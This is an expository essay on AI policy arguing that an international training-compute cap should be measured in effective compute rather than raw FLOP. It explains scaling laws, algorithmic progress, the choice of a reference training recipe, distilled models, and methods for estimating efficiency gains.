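# Effective compute as the unit for the safety margin of an AI training-compute cap

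## What a compute cap margin is and why its unit matters

A compute cap is an agreed maximum on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Miotti (2023) drafted a global cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban developing AI systems above a set level. Negotiators who want a cap to prevent dangerous models will set it below the level at which they think danger begins, and the gap between the two levels is the margin. Most published proposals count computation in raw arithmetic operations, but AI developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same number of operations, so the margin can disappear without any change to the treaty.

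### Counting the computation in a training run

An AI language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Each arithmetic step in this adjustment is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of steps in a training run is its raw compute. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures the speed of a chip or data centre. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car travels.

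*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 5,300 of them to reach 10^24 FLOP in a week, and more in practice, since chips seldom run at full speed.

These figures cover such a wide range that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. From 10^24 to 10^26 is two orders of magnitude. A factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude, and a factor of 30 is about one and a half. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The largest runs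 probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns general knowledge from a huge and varied dataset. Post-training then makes it more useful, for example by fine-tuning it on specific tasks or by reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good answers. Heim and Koessler put the gain from post-training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, even though fine-tuning usually used about 1% of the pretraining compute when they wrote.

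People disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the known scaling relationships describe pretraining and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts all the compute that goes into improving the model before release, including compute used to make synthetic data. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds a large model's compute to the total for a small model distilled from it, meaning one that learns from its outputs. Even raw FLOP therefore needs a definition before it can go into a treaty, though an accountant could calculate the total under any of these definitions.

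### Scaling laws and algorithmic progress

Compute matters because a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls smoothly and predictably as training compute rises. These measured relationships are called scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve with compute, but less evenly. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

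Scaling laws hold for a fixed training recipe. The recipe is everything apart from scale that determines how compute turns into capability: the model's architecture, the data, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the settings, the rules for scaling up, and post-training. MIRI stresses this condition, arguing that scaling laws cannot forecast precisely what the field as a whole will be able to do with a given number of FLOP, because algorithms and data are improving so fast.

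Algorithmic progress is the improvement of recipes, which here includes better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it in two equivalent ways: the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, or the capability available for a fixed amount of compute rises. Under a cap, the second is the worry. Estimates of the speed differ widely, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed.

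### Why treaty drafters cap compute

Nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late. MIRI gives this as the reason for not capping capability directly, though it says that would be more natural because capability is what people fear. Barnett explains why waiting until after training may be too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few. The parameters of the leading openly available models fill only about a terabyte, so anyone who holds them can copy them easily. A government that deleted a dangerous model might have no way of proving to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

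Developers plan large training runs carefully because of the cost, and they can calculate the FLOP in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips can also verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's architecture or data. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the limit will, with the same training recipe, get a weaker model, which is the purpose of the limit. Capability tests are easier to cheat, since a developer can build a model that scores badly on the test and still has the ability.

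Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, because they do not think compute is a good measure of danger. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Governments have set thresholds that fit this role. The EU's AI Act attaches duties such as risk assessment to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

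The same number matters far more in a treaty cap, which allows runs below it and prohibits runs above it, with no later examination to correct a mistake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is stronger against a prohibition than against a filter.

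### Why a cap needs a margin

The main reason for a margin is that the dangerous level of compute is unknown. MIRI says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

A model can also become more capable after its training compute has been counted. Developers may later find better post-training methods that work on old models, and Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about one order of magnitude for this. Users can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more compute when the model runs but adds nothing to the training total. This practice is now widespread among developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

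A wide margin rules out models that would have been safe, namely all those between the cap and the true danger level. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused. States that agree to a wide margin give up medicine, software and growth for it, so they would presumably want it to last.

### The proposed thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. The other four give figures for it: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is a draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button"; Aguirre's essay; and *A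 Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), which is a plan.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | none given | 10^22 FLOP; clusters of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s; changes that increase a model's capability |
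| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

The 10^25 figure is a less strict limit than the table suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals cite, and they write that a run crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Even without it, the lowest and highest bans are three orders of magnitude apart. The lowest is set at a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025, and the highest at about ten times that compute.

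All four limits on a training run are in raw FLOP. Two entries in the table use other units, a chip count and a change in capability, but both belong to the licensing and monitoring rules. Older proposals also generally use raw FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP from other authors, along with one scheme that uses a qualitative level of "unacceptable" risk instead of a number. None of these limits adjusts when training recipes improve.

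### How the margin shrinks

Suppose negotiators cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and believe that danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with current training recipes. (The second number is only for illustration.) The margin is then three orders of magnitude. If better recipes make each FLOP three times as productive every year, a run at the cap after one year produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the original recipes. After two years, the equivalent is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and almost one order of magnitude of the margin is gone. If the yearly gain were tenfold, two years would use up two orders of magnitude.

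In general, if *C* is the cap, *D* the danger level under the old recipe and *g* the yearly gain, the margin left after *t* years is

log10(*D*/*C*) − *t* × log10(*g*)

orders of magnitude. The next table applies this to the same example and adds the top of Barnett's range.

| Yearly gain | Worth of a run at the cap after two years, in old-recipe FLOP | Margin used after two years | Time until all of it is gone |
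|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 0.95 orders of magnitude | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 2 orders of magnitude | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | all 3 | 1.7 years |

The arithmetic is simplified because it applies the same factor for an improvement to small and large runs. Heim and Koessler note that some post-training methods work better on larger models. But the broad result does not depend on such details. The same treaty clause protects the world for six years under the slow estimate and for less than two under the fast one.

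Lowering the cap as training recipes improve would preserve the margin, and Barnett says this will be necessary, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. But the cap would soon become uncomfortably low. At a tenfold yearly gain, holding the original margin for two years means cutting the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they would reach 10^22 in about a week.

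Another response is to stop the recipes from improving. Scher and colleagues combine their cap with a ban on research that would make AI more capable. If the ban worked perfectly, *g* would equal 1 and a margin in raw FLOP would keep its meaning. But MIRI expects one or two more years of progress before such an agreement takes effect, and Barnett adds that states may find it hard to verify that a rival has no secret research programme. A research ban would slow the erosion of the margin, perhaps by a great deal, but the drafters would still need to measure the erosion that remained.

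Deciding how far to lower the cap also requires a measurement. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regular meetings of an expert panel but acknowledge that this leaves open how the panel would choose the new number. They tentatively suggest watching for models that reach a known level of performance with less compute than before and adjusting the threshold accordingly, which amounts to setting an exchange rate between new and old FLOP.

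Effective compute converts a model's training compute into the raw compute that a fixed reference recipe would have needed to match that model. If the treaty stated its limit in this unit, a developer with a better recipe would reach the limit with fewer raw FLOP, and the margin would stay the same width.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler called effective compute highly promising but recommended against using it in regulation for the time being. One reason was that it depends on how well the model performs, which nobody can measure until the model exists. The main attraction of raw compute is that it can be known beforehand. Whether effective compute is worth giving up that advantage depends on whether anyone can estimate it accurately enough to protect a margin of a few orders of magnitude, whether the estimate changes with the benchmark used to measure performance, and whether rival states could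 agree on the figure and check it.

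## Fixing the reference recipe

To work out a model's effective compute, evaluators need to know how well the reference recipe performs at different scales. They train it several times with different amounts of compute, test the results and draw a curve of score against compute. Then they test the new model, find its score on the curve and read off the compute. In symbols, if *P*(*C*) is the score that the reference recipe reaches with *C* FLOP, a model with score *s* has the effective compute *X* that solves

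*P*(*X*) = *s*.

Suppose the reference recipe scores 60 at 10^24 FLOP and 70 at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that scores 70 then has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Its efficiency multiplier, which is effective compute divided by raw compute, is 10.

Because the curve rises with compute, a limit on effective compute is also a limit on the score. In the example, a limit of 10^25 FLOP bans every model that scores above 70, whatever its recipe. A weaker reference recipe might need 10^26 FLOP to score 70, and the treaty would then have to set the limit at 10^26 FLOP to ban the same models. The compute needed to reach the dangerous score would also change, probably by a different factor, so the same gap in capability could be two orders of magnitude with one reference recipe and five with another. The treaty therefore has to name the reference recipe for a margin of three orders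 of magnitude to specify a gap in capability.

### From AlexNet to a general measure

The term goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a study of image recognition. Its baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until they did equally well, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and used half as many operations per pass. OpenAI, where both worked, compared the effect to inflation, since the same amount of compute achieved different results in 2012 and 2019, just as a dollar buys different amounts in different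 years.

Hernandez and Brown also defined effective compute. They imagined scaling up 2012 models to match those of 2018, using more compute, more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in raw compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They had first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget. Nobody could observe that, so they used a written recipe, which anyone can rerun.

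The 44-fold figure answers a slightly different question from the one in their definition. It is the saving when a new network reaches an old score, whereas effective compute is what an old recipe would need to reach a new score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the definition into a procedure:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance.
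2. Add the improvement, keep *C* the same and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that would give the higher performance without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

They called the result the compute-equivalent gain, another name for the efficiency multiplier. They required every model in the comparison to get the best performance possible for its compute, and noted that the result holds only relative to one family of models. They also warned that measuring the saving instead would be equally valid but would give a different number whenever the gain varies with scale.

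### When the multiplier depends on scale

Scaling laws show how the multiplier can vary. A language model's loss falls towards a floor *E*, the part of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Let the reference recipe have the loss *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*) and the new recipe *E* + *B* × *C*^(−*b*), where a larger exponent means that loss falls faster. To find the effective compute *X* of a new model trained with *C* FLOP, set the two losses equal:

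*A* × *X*^(−*a*) = *B* × *C*^(−*b*)

*X* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a*)

Dividing by *C* gives the multiplier:

*X*/*C* = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the multiplier does not depend on *C*, so a treaty could list one number for each new recipe. If *b*/*a* is 1.1, the multiplier grows by about 26% with each tenfold rise in compute, since 10^0.1 is 1.26. A multiplier that inspectors measured at 10^21 FLOP, where tests are cheap, would be twice as large at 10^24 and four times as large at 10^27.

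Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether real recipes have equal exponents. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common choice before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, while a Transformer processes all the tokens of a passage together. The team trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same procedure for choosing the learning rate, then fitted a power law to the best losses of each family. The models were tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and at most 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

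The exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5.

In the formula above, these exponents give a *b*/*a* of about 1.39, so the multiplier grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold rise in compute. The multiplier also depends on which run's compute is held fixed. By the published fits, a Transformer run of 10^17 FLOP matches an LSTM run about 37 times as large, but a Transformer can match an LSTM run of 10^17 FLOP with about 14 times less compute. A treaty has to specify which ratio it uses, and effective compute uses the first.

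Other changes hardly affected the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by reverting four components to their early forms, and its exponent was 0.089. They treat its curve as parallel to the modern Transformer's. Even this small difference in exponent might matter over the range of compute relevant to a treaty, because the multiplier would more than double between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP if the difference persisted.

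### The same models against two references

Gundlach and colleagues then calculated the multiplier for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, assuming that each model gets more compute than the last. For the same models, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year if the reference is an LSTM, but by 0% if it is a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. This dependence on the reference should worry anyone drafting a clause.

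The 0% is largely an assumption, because the team did not train any mixture-of-experts models and took a constant twofold gain from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites later papers that estimate a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, in both cases growing with scale. The true figure with a dense reference is therefore probably above zero. It would still be lower than with an LSTM reference, because only the LSTM comparison includes the Transformer's advantage, which also grows with scale.

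In this example the multiplier grows only because the training runs get larger. If a cap held the runs at one size, an unchanged recipe would keep the same multiplier against any reference. Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that a cap would work better than earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggested, because much of the measured progress came from scaling up.

Scale dependence also makes small tests misleading. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at low and high compute. A compute-dependent advance helps little or even does harm at low compute, but gives a large gain at high compute. The paper classes the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, and layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position, as compute-independent.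 In its own experiments with small language models, compute-independent advances together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

Some of this sorting rests on judgement. Sanderson and colleagues class sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent because it helps most with very long texts, which usually take a lot of compute. This reasoning relies on how people use the technique rather than on a comparison of its gain at two scales. But the experiments are enough to show the danger for a treaty. Inspectors who tested a new technique on small models might find no gain and leave the conversion unchanged, even if the technique gave a tenfold gain at the cap.

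Extrapolating from small runs is the obvious remedy, but it is risky. For the compute levels of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold advantage for the Transformer over the LSTM. Sanderson and colleagues get 20-fold to 50-fold from published results in machine translation, which is fairly close for such different methods. The uncertainty becomes very large at higher compute. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the LSTM at 3,360-fold, including later improvements. When they changed the gap between the two curves' exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a spread of almost two orders of magnitude, or most of a three-order safety margin.

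Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues also found little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they concede that more tuning might narrow the gap.

An LSTM would be a bad reference for a treaty signed today. A recent dense Transformer would be better because its scaling curve should be closer to parallel with those of current models, so the multiplier would depend less on the scale at which it is measured.

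### What the treaty would have to freeze

The reference recipe has to specify more than an architecture, because everything in the next table can change how much compute the recipe needs to reach a given score.

| Part of the recipe | Example of its effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | LSTMs need 7.9 to 29 times as much compute as Transformers in small runs | Gundlach and colleagues |
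| Dataset | Most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Tokenizer | An inefficient one can raise training cost by 68% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Optimiser | A small Transformer needs 1.67 times as much compute with SGD, an older optimiser, as with AdamW | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Tuning effort | A smoother learning-rate schedule often raised measured efficiency 2-fold to 4-fold | Hernandez and Brown |
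| Scaling rule | A better split between parameters and data is worth 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text is worth about 5-fold on science tests | Davidson and colleagues |
| Inference budget | 1,000 times as many attempts at each coding problem is worth over 100-fold | Davidson and colleagues |

A tokenizer or an optimiser is easy to freeze because every state can keep a copy of the software, but tuning effort is much harder to hold constant. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy, almost its final score, after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained one small LSTM with the recommended dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training,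 and got a loss of 6.5. Without dropout, the loss was 5.9. On their fitted curve, removing dropout lowered the loss by as much as using roughly eight times the compute would.

A carelessly tuned reference therefore makes every other model look more advanced than it is. The treaty could reduce this problem by specifying the tuning procedure in the recipe, so that two laboratories would end up with nearly the same curve. The procedure could resemble that of Gundlach and colleagues, who tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, used 5% of the normal amount of data for each trial, and fitted a line through the results to set the rate for every other size.

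The scaling rule determines how much additional compute goes to a larger model and how much to more data. Kaplan scaling, an early rule, puts most of it into the model. The later Chinchilla rule increases model size and data in equal proportion and works better for large runs. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the difference, which puts Chinchilla's advantage at only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, but about 18-fold at 10^24 and 380-fold at 10^27. Negotiators who had tested the Kaplan rule at 10^20 FLOP would have had no reason to object to it, but their reference would have been wrong by a factor of more than 100 at the highest proposed cap.

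Scaling up a recipe also takes more data. Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion. States would have to store and share a dataset of that size, or agree on how the recipe should reuse a smaller one.

The recipe should include post-training because it can change scores a lot with little compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it thinks OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. If the reference recipe had no reasoning training, every reasoning model would land far up the recipe's curve or beyond its end. Part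 of o1's gain came from reasoning for longer before answering, so the treaty also needs to fix how long a model may reason in the test, how many attempts it gets and which tools it may use.

### A public reference suite

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) already provide something close to a frozen recipe in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained dense Transformers in four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine datasets, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training procedure throughout. They gave every model the same 11 tests. They also released the weights, code, training logs and copies of the models saved partway through training, so a state that distrusted the results could reproduce them.

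The suite's largest runs used about 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the lowest proposed cap and about a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Nezhurina and colleagues present their results as reference points and say the results are not sufficient for precise extrapolation to much larger scales.

Their own results show why they are cautious. Models trained on the MixtureVitae dataset ranked near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters but came close to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a strong web dataset, at 1.7 billion. They also warn that a slope can look steep because the smaller model is weak. EuroLLM-1.7B, a model from another team, scores below one of their reference models despite using 13 times as much compute. The steep line from it to a larger EuroLLM model could make the recipe seem to scale better than it does.

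The suite's best model matches SmolLM2-1.7B, another outside model, with about one-eleventh of the compute, so the multiplier would be about 11 if SmolLM2's recipe were the reference. But some of that difference doesn't come from progress. SmolLM2's developers trained it on 11 trillion tokens, over 6,000 per parameter. Developers often train a small model for this long because small models are cheap to run, even though a larger model would make better use of the training compute. The suite's model was trained on almost 600 tokens per parameter, which is also far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so neither run belongs on a curve meant to show the best a recipe can do.

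A group of states could easily afford to extend such a suite up to a low cap, since a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars by MIRI's figure. The runs would also be legal, because a reference model's effective compute equals its raw compute, so a reference run at the limit complies. But the states also need the part of the curve above the limit to decide how far away the danger level is, and the treaty would forbid the runs that could measure it. They would have to rely on extrapolation, or on older models whose recipes happened to be similar to the reference.

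### Scores the reference recipe never reaches

The definition assumes that the reference recipe would eventually match the new model. If the recipe's score levels off first, the equation has no solution and effective compute is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues note that, informally, such a case would require "infinite" compute. Some programs turn a language model into an agent by letting it run code, keep notes or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of these programs, because a language model alone cannot do those tasks at any size.

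The unit becomes unreliable well before that point. On a power-law curve with the Transformer's exponent of 0.093, halving the remaining distance to the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute, so a modest improvement in loss counts as an enormous gain in effective compute. Benchmark results can also convert to enormous gains. Davidson and colleagues studied Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific text, which answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Using a fitted curve, they estimated the gain at 1.2 million-fold on one mathematics test and sixfold on an easier one. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. Hernandez and Brown expected astronomical figures for new capabilities, and recommended looking at the whole scaling curve in such cases.

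A treaty could treat any score that the reference recipe cannot reach as over the limit. That is the cautious choice, and it seems right to me for a broad measure of ability, because a model more capable than any that recipe could produce is the kind the cap exists to stop.

On a narrow test, the same rule could give the wrong result, since a harmless model with a calculator might score higher in arithmetic than the reference ever could. The drafters would do better to choose tests on which the reference's score is still rising with compute at the limit.

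### Distilled models

A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its larger teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took about 10 times as much compute to train.

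A distilled model's effective compute is still well defined, because it depends only on the model's score. This makes it a better measure here than the student's own training compute, which would miss most of what makes the student capable. The multiplier is unreliable, though, because it depends on whether the teacher's training counts. DistilBERT's multiplier is around 30 if only its own training counts. If BERT's training counts too, the total is 1.03 times BERT's compute for slightly less than BERT's performance, and the multiplier falls just below 1.

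If a treaty body derived its conversion from distilled models and applied it to a frontier developer training without a teacher, it would overstate that developer's effective compute perhaps 30-fold. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers match existing capabilities with less compute but does not let them reach higher ones at 10^25 FLOP. The treaty body should therefore exclude distilled models when estimating a general conversion, and test each of them individually.

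If the cap is 10^24 FLOP but developers can still use pre-treaty models trained with 10^26 FLOP as teachers, a student run well below the cap could produce a model far above the intended limit. Aguirre proposes adding the teacher's compute to the student's, which would catch this if the teacher is known. Testing the student's score would catch it even if the teacher is unknown.

### A new paradigm

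A new recipe might gain as much from each doubling of compute as the reference recipe gains from a thousandfold increase, which would make *b*/*a* about 10 in the power-law formula. Effective compute measured against the old reference would then grow by ten orders of magnitude for every tenfold increase in raw compute. If an early version of the new recipe were the reference instead, a year of work that doubled the recipe's efficiency would count as a factor of two.

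Both figures would be correct, but three orders of magnitude in old units makes the margin sound large, while a developer at the limit with the new recipe is only one doubling away from danger. One good idea or a slightly larger run might be enough to provide that doubling.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the closest thing to a recent example. Forethought thinks the gains from it probably grow with scale, but found no conclusive evidence of this and no published formula that relates the gains to compute.

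After a change like this, the states could switch to a new reference recipe without changing which models they allow. They would look up the score at the old limit, find the raw compute with which the new recipe reaches that score, and write that number into the treaty. They would have to convert the danger level in the same way. In the new units, the limit and the danger level would be a factor of two apart, and the states would have to decide whether to lower the limit.

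## Estimating a model's effective compute

If the states have agreed on a reference recipe and a capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks), evaluators can read a finished model's effective compute off the recipe's curve. They need the developer's raw compute only if they also want the efficiency multiplier.

The curve that converts a model's score into effective compute is hard to obtain, and a developer still planning a run has no score to convert. Researchers have tried to measure efficiency gains by training models with old and new methods and comparing them, by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability changes over time, and by fitting statistical models to large collections of published results.

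### Training both recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Set five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP.
2. At each budget, train models of several sizes and find the size with the lowest loss on text held back from training.
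3. Test the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and repeat the runs with different random seeds.
4. Draw a curve of score against compute for each combination.
5. Find the smallest compute at which a newer combination matches the 2019 one, and divide the 2019 compute by it.

The last step estimates the compute saved in reaching an old score, which can differ from the multiplier in the definition of effective compute. With the 2025 recipe and data together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

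At the largest budget, the newer recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain and the newer data alone gave 12-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, three times the gain that the two achieved together. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding up their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the multipliers still overlap a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues found the same with a different set of changes, whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold but which together gave only 7.9-fold. A treaty body therefore shouldn't estimate a developer's total gain by multiplying listed gains for each technique the developer uses. In both of these cases, that method would have overstated the gain by almost half an order of magnitude.

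The great advantage of experiments is that the experimenter decides how much compute each recipe gets. But the experimenter needs the newer recipe, including its data, and a developer may not want to share either. The results are also noisy. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but did worse at the largest, although even there its loss was lower on one of the text collections. The largest budget was also a hundred-thousandth of the lowest proposed cap, which matters because some gains change with scale.

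### Tracking the cheapest model at one level

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, without training any models. Scher is also first author on the draft treaty with the 10^24 FLOP cap. For each index level, Scher listed the models that reached it and kept those that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. A straight line through their release dates and the logarithm of their compute gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

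The results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The lowest comes from two models released five weeks apart, and Scher gave it no weight. The highest, at an index score of 45, comes from six models released within seven months. The median across levels is 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights is 57-fold. The 60-fold rate at the top of Barnett's range comes from this average. Leaving out the single level at 45 would lower the average to about 25-fold.

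Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the results depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Shah thought their developers had used extra compute to make up for poor efficiency, so almost any later model would look like a big advance. Scher reran the analysis without them and got the same median, 16-fold, and a weighted average of 44-fold. Shah withdrew that claim but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. Scher also puts little trust in the exact figures, and guesses 20-fold overall for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

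Shah is right in principle to worry about the starting point. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but there was no good estimate of its compute, so the data could not include it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that would be a 5-fold efficiency gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

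The method also counts distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. This is reasonable for Scher's purpose of finding out how quickly others can match an existing capability. But it makes the rate a poor guide for developers who train without a teacher model.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The figure that people quote most often, a threefold gain per year, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used 231 language models. Its formula relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, its amount of training data and its year of release. A simplified version with data alone shows how the estimate works:

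ln *L* = constant − *β* × ln *D* − *γ* × *t*

Here *L* is the loss, *D* is the amount of data and *t* is the year. One year of progress lowers ln *L* by *γ*, the same amount as raising ln *D* by *γ*/*β*. So *γ*/*β* is the yearly rate of progress in natural-log units, and any error in *β* also makes this rate wrong.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that *β* is probably wrong. The formula treats every developer in a given year as equally good, which is false. Developers also use small experiments to learn how good their recipe is before deciding how much data and compute to use on the large run. Recipe quality, which the formula leaves out, may therefore correlate with scale.

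If laboratories with better training recipes also train on more data, both lower their models' loss, but the whole reduction is counted in the fitted *β* as an effect of data. This makes *β* too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. It could easily happen, since a company with strong engineers may be good at both. But a company with a much better recipe might instead stop at a modest scale because it is already ahead, which would make *β* too low and the rate too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

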